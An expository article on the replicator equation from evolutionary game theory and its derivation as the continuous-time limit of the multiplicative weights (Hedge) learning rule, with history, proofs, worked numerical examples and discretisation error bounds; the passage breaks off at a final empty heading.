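# Replicator Dynamics as the Continuous-Time Form of the Multiplicative Weights Update

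## What are the replicator dynamic and the multiplicative weights update?

The replicator dynamic is a differential equation from evolutionary game theory. It describes a large population whose members use different strategies. Each strategy's share of the population grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The multiplicative weights update, also called exponential weights or Hedge, is a learning rule from computer science for choosing repeatedly among the same options. After each round, it multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of the payoff that option would have earned, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

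The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published the replicator equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection. Computer scientists arrived at the multiplicative weights update around 1990 while studying how to combine the forecasts of many advisers. As the update's step size shrinks towards zero, the path of its probabilities approaches a solution of the replicator equation.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

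A finite game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. In a simple example, two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Both earn the same amount:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 2 | 0 |
| Play B | 0 | 1 |

A mixed strategy $x$ is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The payoff vector $v$ lists each action's expected payoff against the other players' current strategies. If the other player chooses A with probability $q$, then A is worth $2q$ and B is worth $1-q$, so $v = (2q,\, 1-q)$. The player's own expected payoff is the average of $v$ weighted by $x$, or $\sum_a x_a v_a$. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, treat strategies and payoff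 vectors as different kinds of object. This distinction is useful here because total payoffs can grow without limit, while probabilities must sum to one. An action's score, $y$, is its starting value plus its total payoff over the rounds so far.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by deviating alone. It is strict if every such deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, and interior if every action has positive probability. The example has two strict equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. It also has an interior equilibrium, where each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Against that strategy, A and B both have an expected payoff of 2/3, so a player neither gains nor loses by deviating.

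The example is also a potential game, which means that whenever a player deviates, the change in a single function equals that player's gain. Here that function is the common payoff. Reversing the sign of the second player's payoffs gives a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The second player now wants to mismatch, so both strict equilibria disappear. The interior equilibrium remains, with the same probabilities.

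A player's regret over many rounds is the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the total payoff the player actually earned. Suppose that in the original game the other player chooses A, A, B while the first player chooses B, A, A. The first player earns 0, 2 and 0. Always playing A would have earned 4 and always playing B would have earned 1, so the regret is 4 − 2 = 2. This comparison holds the other player's choices fixed, although a real opponent might have reacted to a different sequence.

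Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a strategy $x$ is from a reference strategy $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,x) = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{x_a}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $x$ is zero only when the two are equal. It is about 0.06 from the interior equilibrium $p = (1/3,\, 2/3)$ to an even split, and about 0.93 from the same $p$ to $x = (0.9,\, 0.1)$. It grows without bound as $x$ approaches pure A, because $p$ still puts weight on B. Swapping $p$ and $x$ generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

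### The replicator equation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* divides evolutionary game theory into two branches. One descends from John Maynard Smith and George Price, who in 1973 defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as, roughly, a state of the population in which any small group of deviants does worse than everyone else. This definition doesn't require a model of how the population changes over time. The other branch models this change explicitly. Taylor and Jonker introduced its basic equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978) to find out whether a population moved slightly away from a stable strategy would return to it.

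They assumed that individuals reproduce asexually, that each one plays the same pure strategy all its life, and that offspring play what their parent played. Payoff is fitness in a literal sense. In a short time $\Delta t$, each user of strategy $a$ adds $v_a \Delta t$ individuals to the population, so the number of $a$-users grows exponentially at rate $v_a$. The population as a whole grows at the average of these rates. What happens to the share $x_a$ therefore depends on the difference:

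$$\dot{x}_a = x_a\Big(v_a(x) - \sum_b x_b\, v_b(x)\Big).$$

This is the replicator dynamic for one population. The factor $x_a$ appears because strategies spread only by copying, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at a share of zero. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the dynamic, because it depends only on the difference between each strategy's payoff and the average.

Suppose the members of the population meet in random pairs to play the A/B game. With $x_A$ for the share of A-players, the equation becomes

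$$\dot{x}_A = x_A(1-x_A)(3x_A - 1).$$

A spreads until nearly everyone plays it if its share starts above one third, and B takes over if A's share starts below that. When the population is evenly split, A's share rises by 1/8 per unit of time.

With several players, or several populations that each fill one role in the game, every player $i$ has an equation of the same form, in which $v_{i,a}$ depends on what the others do:

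$$\dot{x}_{i,a} = x_{i,a}\Big(v_{i,a}(x) - \sum_b x_{i,b}\, v_{i,b}(x)\Big).$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of this system, but some rest points are not equilibria. In the zero-sum version of the example, if everyone in both populations plays A, the second population would do better by playing B. It keeps playing A because it has no B-players to copy.

The replicator equation can also describe a population without births and deaths. Taylor and Jonker mention that individuals might instead switch to strategies that are doing well. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) give a precise version of this idea, which they trace to Dirk Helbing. Each agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population. If the other agent is earning more, the first switches to the other's strategy with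 a probability proportional to the difference in payoff; otherwise it keeps its own. The replicator equation again describes the average effect of these switches over short intervals.

### The multiplicative weights rule

The learning rule began with a different problem, which Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) illustrate in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* with an investor who must predict each morning whether a stock will rise or fall, after hearing several experts' predictions. The experts may be ignorant or may all copy one another, and the stock may move in any way. The investor wants to make not many more mistakes than the best expert, without knowing in advance who that is. Following the majority fails because most experts could be wrong every day.

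Littlestone and Warmuth (1992; earlier versions 1989, journal article 1994), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, solved this by giving each predictor an initial weight of one and taking a weighted majority vote. When the vote is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every predictor that erred by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 0$, a single mistake permanently eliminates a predictor, which works only if one of them is perfect. A positive $\beta$ lets a good predictor survive some errors. Littlestone and Warmuth also studied a randomised version that follows one predictor, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. In this version, the normalised weights are a mixed strategy in the game-theoretic sense.

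Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) moved from yes-or-no predictions to decisions with general losses. Its construction includes both the Weighted Majority Algorithm and Bayes' rule as special cases. In the Bayesian case, each option is a hypothesis, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Multiplying the option's weight by the exponential of that payoff is the same as multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

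The form closest to game theory is the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. Their opening example is a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. Before each race, he divides a fixed sum among them according to how well they have done so far. Each option, here a friend, has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round and no longer makes predictions. An adversary who knows the current division may choose these losses, and the gambler's loss is their average, weighted by the share of money he gave each friend. In one of their applications, the options are the actions in a repeated matrix game such as rock–paper–scissors.

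In the notation of payoffs, the rule is

$$x_a(t+1) = \frac{x_a(t)\, e^{\eta v_a(t)}}{\sum_b x_b(t)\, e^{\eta v_b(t)}},$$

where $\eta > 0$ is the step size, or learning rate. A loss is a negative payoff, so multiplying by $\beta$ after each mistake is the same as using $\eta = \log(1/\beta)$. Over many rounds the multiplications become a sum in the exponent. If the initial probabilities are equal, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times its cumulative payoff, and the map that turns scores into probabilities in this way is the logit map, or softmax.

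If a player of the A/B game starts from an even split against an opponent who also mixes evenly, the payoff vector is $(1,\, 1/2)$. One multiplicative weights update with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.5125. This increase is almost exactly $\eta$ times the rate of 1/8 that the replicator equation gives at the same point. With $\eta = 5$, the probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.92.

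Some authors, including Arora and colleagues in their main algorithm, replace the exponential factor with a linear one, $1 + \eta v_a$. The original Hedge analysis allowed any factor between an exponential and a straight line. A version of the linear rule appeared in biology about a decade before anyone used it to combine predictions. In 1978, Taylor and Jonker modeled species with separate generations by multiplying each share by $(1 + v_a)/(1 + \bar v)$ from one generation to the next, where $\bar v$ is the average fitness. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos point out that this type of biological model is mathematically the same as linear multiplicative weights. From here on, "multiplicative weights update" means the exponential form.

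### Shares of a population, or one player's probabilities

The symbol $x$ has had two meanings so far. In biology, $x_a$ is the fraction of a population that uses strategy $a$. It changes because some types leave more offspring than others, even if no individual learns anything. In computer science, $x_a$ is the probability that a single decision maker chooses $a$, and it changes when the decision maker revises it.

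This makes no mathematical difference, and *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009) presents both interpretations before using a single equation for the two. It does affect how plausible the model is. In a population, every strategy in use earns its payoff, and selection acts on the results without anyone having to record them. A single player sees only the payoff of the action taken, but the rule requires the whole vector $v$, including what the other actions would have earned. A player who knows the game and sees the opponents' moves can calculate the missing payoffs, but one who sees only the payoff received has to estimate them and needs a modified algorithm.

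In the single-population equation, the population plays against itself, so $x$ is both the strategy and the opposing strategy. In a symmetric game, this is equivalent to two players who start from the same mixed strategy and follow the same equation. Their strategies stay equal because they face identical payoff vectors at every moment.

### How the two literatures met

During the 1990s, researchers increasingly applied the learning rule to game theory. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, applied it to repeated games and used its analysis to give a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem, the founding result on zero-sum games. Their *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) appeared in an economics journal, *Games and Economic Behavior*. The same volume contains Rustichini's *Optimal properties of stimulus response learning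 models* (1999). Mertikopoulos and Sandholm credit Rustichini with observing that logit choice based on cumulative payoffs makes mixed strategies follow the replicator dynamic.

The observation took a while to become widely known. *Exponential weight algorithm in continuous time* (Sorin, 2007; in print 2009) defines a version of the learning rule in which an integral of payoffs replaces the sum. Sorin used continuous time because it shortens proofs about regret, and showed how to carry their conclusions back to the discrete algorithm. The paper never mentions the replicator dynamic, although the process it defines solves the replicator equation.

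In 2009, Hofbauer and colleagues proved that continuous exponential weights solve the replicator equation for any bounded stream of payoffs, whether it comes from rational opponents, other populations or nature. Sorin (2020) later named this one-sided version the unilateral replicator dynamic in the survey *Replicator Dynamics*. It makes no assumptions about how the other side behaves, and computer scientists had posed the problem of expert advice the same way from the start.

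## How does a softmax of cumulative payoffs give the replicator equation?

Consider one player with a finite set of actions and a stream of payoff vectors $v(t)$, where $v_a(t)$ is the payoff of action $a$ at time $t$. The payoffs stay within some fixed range, but otherwise they can come from anywhere. They may even depend on what the player did earlier, as Sorin points out in the survey that named the unilateral replicator dynamic. The player keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into a mixed strategy with the softmax:

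$$y_a(t) = y_a(0) + \int_0^t v_a(s)\,ds, \qquad x_a(t) = \frac{e^{y_a(t)}}{\sum_b e^{y_b(t)}}.$$

The first equation is the same as $\dot y_a = v_a$, where the dot means the time derivative. The learning rate is 1 for now.

### From scores to shares

The calculation is shortest in logarithms. Taking the log of the softmax gives

$$\log x_a = y_a - \log \sum_b e^{y_b}.$$

The derivative of the first term is $v_a$. The derivative of the second is

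$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \sum_b e^{y_b} = \frac{\sum_b e^{y_b}\,\dot y_b}{\sum_c e^{y_c}} = \sum_b x_b v_b,$$

which is the player's average payoff. Since the derivative of $\log x_a$ is $\dot x_a / x_a$, multiplying through by $x_a$ leaves

$$\dot x_a = x_a\Big(v_a - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big).$$

This is the replicator equation. Hofbauer and colleagues prove it in the same way, and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm get there with the quotient rule.

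The average payoff comes from the denominator of the softmax, which makes the probabilities sum to one. In Taylor and Jonker's biological model, $e^{y_a}$ corresponds to the number of individuals who use strategy $a$, and the softmax converts these numbers into population shares.

The same result in matrix form is $\dot x = (\mathrm{diag}(x) - xx^\top)\,v$, where $\mathrm{diag}(x)$ is the matrix with $x$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, observe that the matrix in brackets is the derivative of the softmax with respect to the scores. So a small increase $\varepsilon$ in the score of $b$ raises $x_b$ by about $\varepsilon x_b(1-x_b)$ and takes about $\varepsilon x_a x_b$ from every other action $a$, which means that actions with larger shares lose more.

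The derivation holds whatever the source of $v$, so it applies to each player in a game separately. Each player's payoff vector depends on the other players' strategies, which depend on those players' scores. The scores therefore follow a closed system, $\dot y_i = v_i(x)$ with $x_i = \mathrm{softmax}(y_i)$ for every player $i$. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that this system has a unique solution from any initial scores, and that the solution exists for all time.

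The derivation depends on how the scores accumulate. For any scores, the softmax gives $\dot x_a = x_a(\dot y_a - \sum_b x_b \dot y_b)$, which becomes the replicator equation only when $\dot y_a = v_a$, up to a term common to all actions. If the scores discount old payoffs, so that $\dot y_a = v_a - y_a$, the equation gains an extra term that pulls the strategy towards an even mix. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?*, treat such variants as different filters placed before the same softmax, where a plain integral gives the standard replicator dynamic.

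Random noise also limits this result, because the ordinary chain rule fails for quantities that noise disturbs continuously. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009), in *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations*, added noise to the payoffs that a softmax learner observes. Their equation for the learner's strategy matches the one Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris had obtained by adding random shocks to the growth of each type in a population only when there is no noise. With such shocks, the logarithm of a type's numbers grows on average at its payoff minus half the variance of the shocks, whereas a noisy learner's score grows on average at the payoff itself.

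### From shares back to scores

The converse is also true. Let $x(t)$ be any solution of the replicator equation for the stream $v(t)$, and suppose that every action has a positive share at the start. Define scores by

$$y_a(t) = \log x_a(0) + \int_0^t v_a(s)\,ds.$$

At time zero, the softmax of these scores is $x(0)$, because the exponentials are the shares $x_a(0)$ and already sum to one. At later times, by the calculation above, it solves the replicator equation for the same stream. The right-hand side of that equation is quadratic in $x$ with bounded coefficients, so a standard theorem on differential equations guarantees a single solution from each starting point. The softmax path and the original solution are therefore the same:

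$$x_a(t) = \frac{x_a(0)\,\exp\!\int_0^t v_a(s)\,ds}{\sum_b x_b(0)\,\exp\!\int_0^t v_b(s)\,ds}.$$

For a game, we first take a solution $x(t)$, compute the payoff vectors along it, and treat them as the given stream. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

This formula solves the equation completely if the payoffs are constant, or if they are outside the player's control and known in advance. In a game, the integrals depend on the strategies one is trying to find, so the formula alone doesn't predict future play. It does show that past play affects a player's current strategy only through each action's cumulative payoff.

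Because the converse applies to every interior solution, it also covers populations in which nobody computes an exponential. The imitators described earlier, who copy better-paid neighbours, end up with the shares that a softmax of cumulative payoffs would give. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe another case, from Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin's work on a learning rule of John Cross. The player keeps no scores and sees only the payoff received, a number between 0 and 1. That number is the fraction of the remaining distance by which the player's strategy moves towards the action just chosen. A payoff of 0.3, for example, moves the strategy 30% of the way to always choosing that action. Averaging over the player's random choices gives

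$$\dot x_a = x_a(1-x_a)v_a - \sum_{b\neq a} x_b x_a v_b,$$

which rearranges into the replicator equation. Observing that someone's strategy follows this equation is therefore not enough to establish that they add up payoffs and apply a softmax.

### Constants, ratios and missing actions

Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, so the strategy stays the same. Choosing $y_a(0) = \log x_a(0)$ was therefore only the most convenient of many options that give the same strategy. Abdelraouf and Shamma note that these uniform shifts are the only changes in the scores that leave the strategy unchanged. A strategy therefore determines the differences between scores but not their overall level.

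The number $c$ may also vary over time. Subtracting the player's own cumulative payoff from every score turns each score into the regret for not having played that action throughout. Sorin's paper on exponential weights in continuous time uses this subtraction to show that cumulative regrets produce the same strategy as cumulative payoffs.

For any two actions $a$ and $b$ with positive shares, the average payoff cancels when one equation for $\log x$ is subtracted from the other:

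$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_a}{x_b} = v_a - v_b.$$

A third action can affect the odds between $a$ and $b$ only by changing their payoffs. With $n$ actions, the $n-1$ log-ratios against one reference action determine the whole strategy, and *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020), among other works, uses them as coordinates. Any real values of these log-ratios give positive probabilities that sum to one, without a separate constraint.

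Because of this property of ratios, a softmax model of choice can make implausible predictions when one option is split into several equivalent ones. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, illustrate this with an example by the economist Daniel McFadden. Commuters choose between a car with a score of −1/2 and a bus with a score of −1, so the odds are about 1.65 to 1 in favour of the car. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. If commuters treat these as two options, each with a score of −1, the odds of taking the car over a bus of either colour fall to about 0.82 to 1, even though travel times haven't changed.

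In the replicator equation, the outcome depends on the starting shares. If each colour starts with half of the original bus riders, its initial score is $\log 2$ lower than the original bus score, and the two colours together keep the share that buses had before. The paradox arises when every option gets the same initial score, regardless of how finely the options are divided.

An action with a share of zero has no finite score, since $\log x$ goes to $-\infty$ as $x$ approaches zero, but the replicator equation still applies to it. A constant share of zero satisfies the equation, and solutions are unique, so a share that starts at zero stays there. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives this argument and also shows that the shares keep summing to one, because the right-hand sides add up to the average payoff minus itself, which is zero.

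A positive share never reaches zero in finite time. If all payoffs lie between $-c$ and $c$, a share can shrink at a relative rate of at most $2c$, so it is at least $x_a(0)e^{-2ct}$ at time $t$. When some actions have zero share, we apply the softmax by leaving them out of the sum.

### A worked example

Let the initial shares be $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$ and the payoffs stay at $(2,\,1,\,0)$. The action with the highest payoff begins with the smallest share. At $t = 1$ the three weights in the explicit formula are

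$$0.2\,e^{2} \approx 1.478, \qquad 0.3\,e \approx 0.815, \qquad 0.5.$$

The weights sum to about 2.793, and dividing by this total gives shares of about $(0.529,\,0.292,\,0.179)$. The odds of the first action against the second have risen from 2/3 to about 1.81, a factor of $e$, because their payoffs differ by 1 for one unit of time.

| Time | First action (payoff 2) | Second action (payoff 1) | Third action (payoff 0) |
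|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 0.46 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.163 | 0.037 |

The second action's payoff is always 1, but its share first rises and then falls. The average payoff starts at 0.7, so the second action is above average and its share grows. As the first action spreads, the average rises, reaching 1 at about $t = 0.46$. After that, the second action is below average and its share falls.

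### The learning rate

A learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the scores before they enter the softmax, so that $x_a$ is proportional to $e^{\eta y_a}$. The derivation then gives

$$\dot x_a = \eta\, x_a\Big(v_a - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big).$$

To start from a given strategy $x(0)$, the initial scores now have to be $\log x_a(0)/\eta$, up to a common constant.

When payoffs depend only on current strategies, the value of a rate $\eta$ shared by all players affects the speed of the motion but not its path. In the worked example, the shares in the row for $t = 1$ would occur at $t = 0.5$ with $\eta = 2$ and at $t = 10$ with $\eta = 0.1$. If payoffs also vary with time independently of the strategies, the rate can change the path too. For example, if the better of two actions switches once per unit of time, a player with a higher rate moves further towards each action before the next switch, and so follows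 a different path.

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas compare the learning rate to an inverse temperature. For fixed scores, a rate near zero gives an almost even mix, while a very high rate puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest score. The rate has a weaker effect here because the scores keep growing. If one action keeps a fixed payoff lead over the others, a player with a low rate will also end up playing it almost all the time, but will take longer to do so.

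Players can also learn at different rates. Each player's replicator equation then has its own factor $\eta_i$, and the path itself can change. In the A/B game from the previous section, suppose player 1 starts by choosing A with probability 0.2 and player 2 with probability 0.6. A is the better action against anyone who plays it with probability above 1/3, so player 1 moves towards A while player 2 moves towards B. The outcome depends on who crosses 1/3 first. If the players learn at the same rate, player 1 crosses first, after which A is better for both players and both converge to it. If player 2 learns four times as fast, player 2 crosses first and both converge to B.

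Relative entropy makes it possible to check this without solving the equations. Write $p$ and $q$ for the two players' probabilities of A, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the relative entropies from the interior equilibrium strategy $(1/3,\,2/3)$ to their current strategies. Differentiating with the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{\dot D_1}{\eta_1} = \frac{\dot D_2}{\eta_2} = 3\Big(p-\tfrac13\Big)\Big(q-\tfrac13\Big).$$

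While the players are on opposite sides of 1/3, $D_1/\eta_1$ and $D_2/\eta_2$ fall by the same amount over any period, so the smaller one reaches zero first. Initially, $D_1$ is about 0.049 and $D_2$ is about 0.145. With equal learning rates, player 1's ratio is smaller. If player 2 learns four times as fast, we compare 0.049 with 0.145/4, or about 0.036, so player 2's ratio is smaller. The outcome switches when player 2 learns about three times as fast as player 1.

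### Why the exponential? Expected score plus entropy

The softmax has been a given so far, but it is also the solution to an optimisation problem. A player who wanted only the highest expected score $\sum_a x_a y_a$ would put all the probability on the leading action and jump to another whenever the lead changed. The softmax results from adding the Shannon entropy of the strategy to this objective:

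$$\max_x\;\; \sum_a x_a y_a \;-\; \sum_a x_a \log x_a \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_a x_a = 1.$$

The entropy, $-\sum_a x_a\log x_a$, is zero when one action has all the probability and largest, at $\log n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely, so it favours spreading probability across actions. Its negative is the regulariser, the convex penalty that makes the best choice unique. Other regularisers give other choice rules and usually other differential equations.

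The proof is a short exercise with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_a$ to zero gives

$$y_a - \log x_a - 1 - \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_a = e^{-1-\lambda}\,e^{y_a}.$$

The factor $e^{-1-\lambda}$ is the same for all actions. Since the probabilities sum to one, it equals $1/\sum_b e^{y_b}$, so $x$ is the softmax of $y$. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) gives the same calculation, and *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) calls the result the Gibbs variational principle, a name from statistical physics.

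It's also possible to see the answer without calculus, by rewriting the objective as

$$\log\sum_b e^{y_b} \;-\; D\big(x\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(y)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $x$. The relative entropy is zero when $x$ is the softmax of $y$ and positive otherwise, so any other strategy does worse by that amount.

In the worked example, the scores at $t=1$ are about $(0.39,\,-0.20,\,-0.69)$. Always choosing the first action would give an expected score of 0.39 and no entropy. The softmax strategy has an expected score of 0.02 and an entropy of 1.00, for a higher total of 1.03. With a learning rate $\eta$, the entropy has weight $1/\eta$ in the objective, so a lower learning rate gives a more mixed strategy with a lower expected score.

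If the initial scores are $\log x_a(0)$, the same problem can be written in terms of the payoffs alone. With $V_a(t) = \int_0^t v_a(s)\,ds$ for the cumulative payoff of action $a$, the replicator dynamic's strategy at time $t$ is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a x_a V_a(t) - D\big(x\,\|\,x(0)\big).$$

At the start, all the cumulative payoffs are zero, so the best choice is to stay at $x(0)$. As differences between the payoffs build up, moving away from $x(0)$ becomes worth the penalty. Giving any probability to an action that has zero probability in $x(0)$ would make the penalty infinite, so that action stays at zero however large its payoff becomes.

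## In what sense is the multiplicative weights update a discrete version of the replicator dynamic?

A player who learns in rounds adds up payoffs once per round instead of continuously. If each round counts as $\eta$ units of time, the multiplicative weights update approximately follows the replicator dynamic, and the approximation improves as $\eta$ shrinks. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, call it a folk result that the update is essentially an Euler discretisation of the dynamic, and remark that authors often omit the derivation. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for differential equations, computes the rate of change at the current point, moves at that rate for a short time, and repeats. The multiplicative weights update applies this method to the scores, which gives a different result from applying it to the probabilities.

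### An Euler step on the scores

In continuous time the scores satisfy $\dot y = v(x)$, with $x = \mathrm{softmax}(y)$. An Euler step of length $\eta$ holds the payoff vector at its current value:

$$y(t+\eta) = y(t) + \eta\, v(x(t)), \qquad x(t+\eta) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(y(t+\eta)\big).$$

Adding $\eta v_a$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $e^{\eta v_a}$, so this step is the multiplicative weights update. The update approximates only the change in the scores, replacing the exact integral $\int_t^{t+\eta} v(x(s))\,ds$ with $\eta\, v(x(t))$.

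If payoffs stay constant during the step, the update matches the replicator dynamic exactly for any $\eta$. In the worked example of the previous section, where the payoffs are always $(2,\,1,\,0)$, a single step of size 1 gives the same shares as ten steps of size 0.1 or the differential equation. All the error therefore comes from payoffs that change during a step. In a game, they change because the other players are also adjusting, while the update keeps using the payoffs from the start of the round.

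In the A/B game, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ from an even split in a single population raises the share of A to 0.5125, while the replicator dynamic reaches 0.5130 in the same time. The update falls short because A's advantage over B grows as A spreads, and the update doesn't reflect this growth until the next round.

### Exponential weights, linear weights and Euler on the shares

Applying Euler's method directly to the replicator equation gives a different rule,

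$$x_a(t+\eta) = x_a + \eta\, x_a(v_a - \bar v),$$

where $\bar v = \sum_b x_b v_b$ is the average payoff. The linear version of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each share by $1+\eta v_a$ and rescales, is different again. The table compares one step of size 0.5 from $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$ with payoffs $(2,\,1,\,0)$. Since these payoffs are constant, the exponential rule gives the exact replicator solution.

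| Rule | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.353 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| Euler on the shares | 0.330 | 0.345 | 0.325 |
| Linear weights | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.370 |

Applying Euler's method to the shares gives the second action too large a share because the method holds the average payoff at its initial value of 0.7, while in the exact solution the average rises during the step. The agreement on the third action is a coincidence.

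The linear rule changes the shares by $\eta\, x_a(v_a-\bar v)/(1+\eta\bar v)$. This step has the same direction as the Euler step on the shares but, in this example, is only 74% as long. Its length depends on the average payoff, so adding a constant to every payoff changes the linear rule's result but not the results of the other two rules. With payoffs $(1,\,0,\,-1)$ instead of $(2,\,1,\,0)$, the linear rule gives $(0.353,\,0.353,\,0.294)$. Subtracting the average payoff from every action's payoff makes the linear rule identical to Euler on the shares. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, use this identity to extend a regret bound for linear weights to the Euler rule.

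Applying Euler's method to the shares also requires a limit on the step size. In the example, any $\eta$ above about 1.43 would make the third share negative. Exponential weights give positive probabilities for any step size.

For small $\eta$, a Taylor expansion shows where the rules part:

$$x_a(t+\eta) = x_a + \eta\, x_a(v_a-\bar v) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,x_a\Big((v_a-\bar v)^2 - \sigma^2\Big) + O(\eta^3).$$

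This is the expansion for exponential weights, with $\sigma^2 = \sum_b x_b(v_b-\bar v)^2$ for the variance of payoffs across actions. The terms up to order $\eta$ are the same for all three rules, and they are the whole of the Euler step on the shares. For linear weights, the term in $\eta^2$ is $-\eta^2 x_a\bar v(v_a-\bar v)$. The replicator dynamic has every term that exponential weights have up to order $\eta^2$, plus one more:

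$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,x_a\Big(\dot v_a - \sum_b x_b \dot v_b\Big).$$

$\dot v$ is the rate at which payoffs change along the solution, so this term is zero when payoffs are constant. In the A/B step above, the term is about 0.0005, which accounts for the difference between 0.5125 and 0.5130.

Krichene and colleagues also describe exponential weights and Euler on the shares as differing in the penalty for moving away from the current strategy $x$. Under each rule, the new strategy $x'$ maximises $\eta\sum_a x'_a v_a$ minus this penalty. For exponential weights, the penalty is the relative entropy $D(x'\,\|\,x)$. For Euler on the shares, it is $\tfrac12\sum_a (x'_a-x_a)^2/x_a$, as long as the step keeps all shares positive. This approximates the relative entropy when $x'$ is close to $x$.

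### How the error grows over many rounds

To bound the error over a fixed time $T$, suppose all payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, and let $L$ be a constant such that changing the scores by at most $\varepsilon$ changes every payoff by at most $L\varepsilon$. At time $s$ into a round, the scores have moved by at most $Ms$, so the payoffs have changed by at most $LMs$. Integrating this over the round bounds the error in the scores by $LM\eta^2/2$.

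There are $T/\eta$ rounds, so errors of order $\eta^2$ add up to something of order $\eta$. An existing error also leads to slightly wrong payoffs, which can enlarge it by a factor of up to $1+L\eta$ per round. Summing the resulting geometric series gives

$$\text{error in any score at time } T \;\le\; \frac{M\eta}{2}\big(e^{LT}-1\big).$$

An error of $\varepsilon$ in the scores changes a probability by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the bound for the probabilities is half as large.

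Andrade and colleagues sum the errors in a similar way, but they bound each round's error in the probabilities by $1-e^{-2\eta}$. This bound is of order $\eta$, so their total over $T/\eta$ rounds does not shrink with the step size. With the estimate of order $\eta^2$, which they also give for the scores, the total does shrink.

In the A/B game, starting from an even split, the replicator dynamic brings the share of A to 0.892 at $T=2$. The update's error roughly halves each time the step does:

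| Step size | Rounds | Share of A at $T=2$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.797 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.867 | 0.025 |

The bound is very loose for this game. With $M=2$, $L=1$ and a step of 0.25, it guarantees only that the error is below 0.80.

The factor $e^{LT}$ is a worse problem than the loose constant because it makes the bound useless for long horizons. Halving the step size lets the bound guarantee a given accuracy for only $(\log 2)/L$ longer, or about 0.69 time units in this game. For any fixed $\eta$, the bound eventually exceeds 1 and no longer restricts a probability, so it doesn't show where the update ends up as $T$ goes to infinity.

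Multiplicative weights and the replicator dynamic can converge to different equilibria from the same starting point. Suppose two players of the A/B game learn at the same rate, and initially player 1 chooses A with probability 0.2 and player 2 with probability 0.487. The relative entropy from the interior equilibrium is about 0.0487 for player 1 and 0.0483 for player 2. As in the previous section, the player with the smaller value crosses the threshold of 1/3 first. Player 2's probability therefore falls below 1/3 before player 1's rises above it, and under the replicator dynamic both players converge to B. With multiplicative weights and $\eta = 1$, both probabilities are above 1/3 after four rounds, and the players converge to A.

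With a small enough step, the update would also take this pair to B. But other starting points lie even closer to the boundary between the two outcomes, and from there a tiny error can still change the result. With a fixed step size, the update can even cycle or become chaotic in games where the replicator dynamic converges.

Andrade and colleagues run into the same limit when they build computations into the replicator dynamic of a game. They can choose a step small enough for the update to reproduce a computation, but only if they know in advance how long the computation can run.

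### Other rules with the same limit

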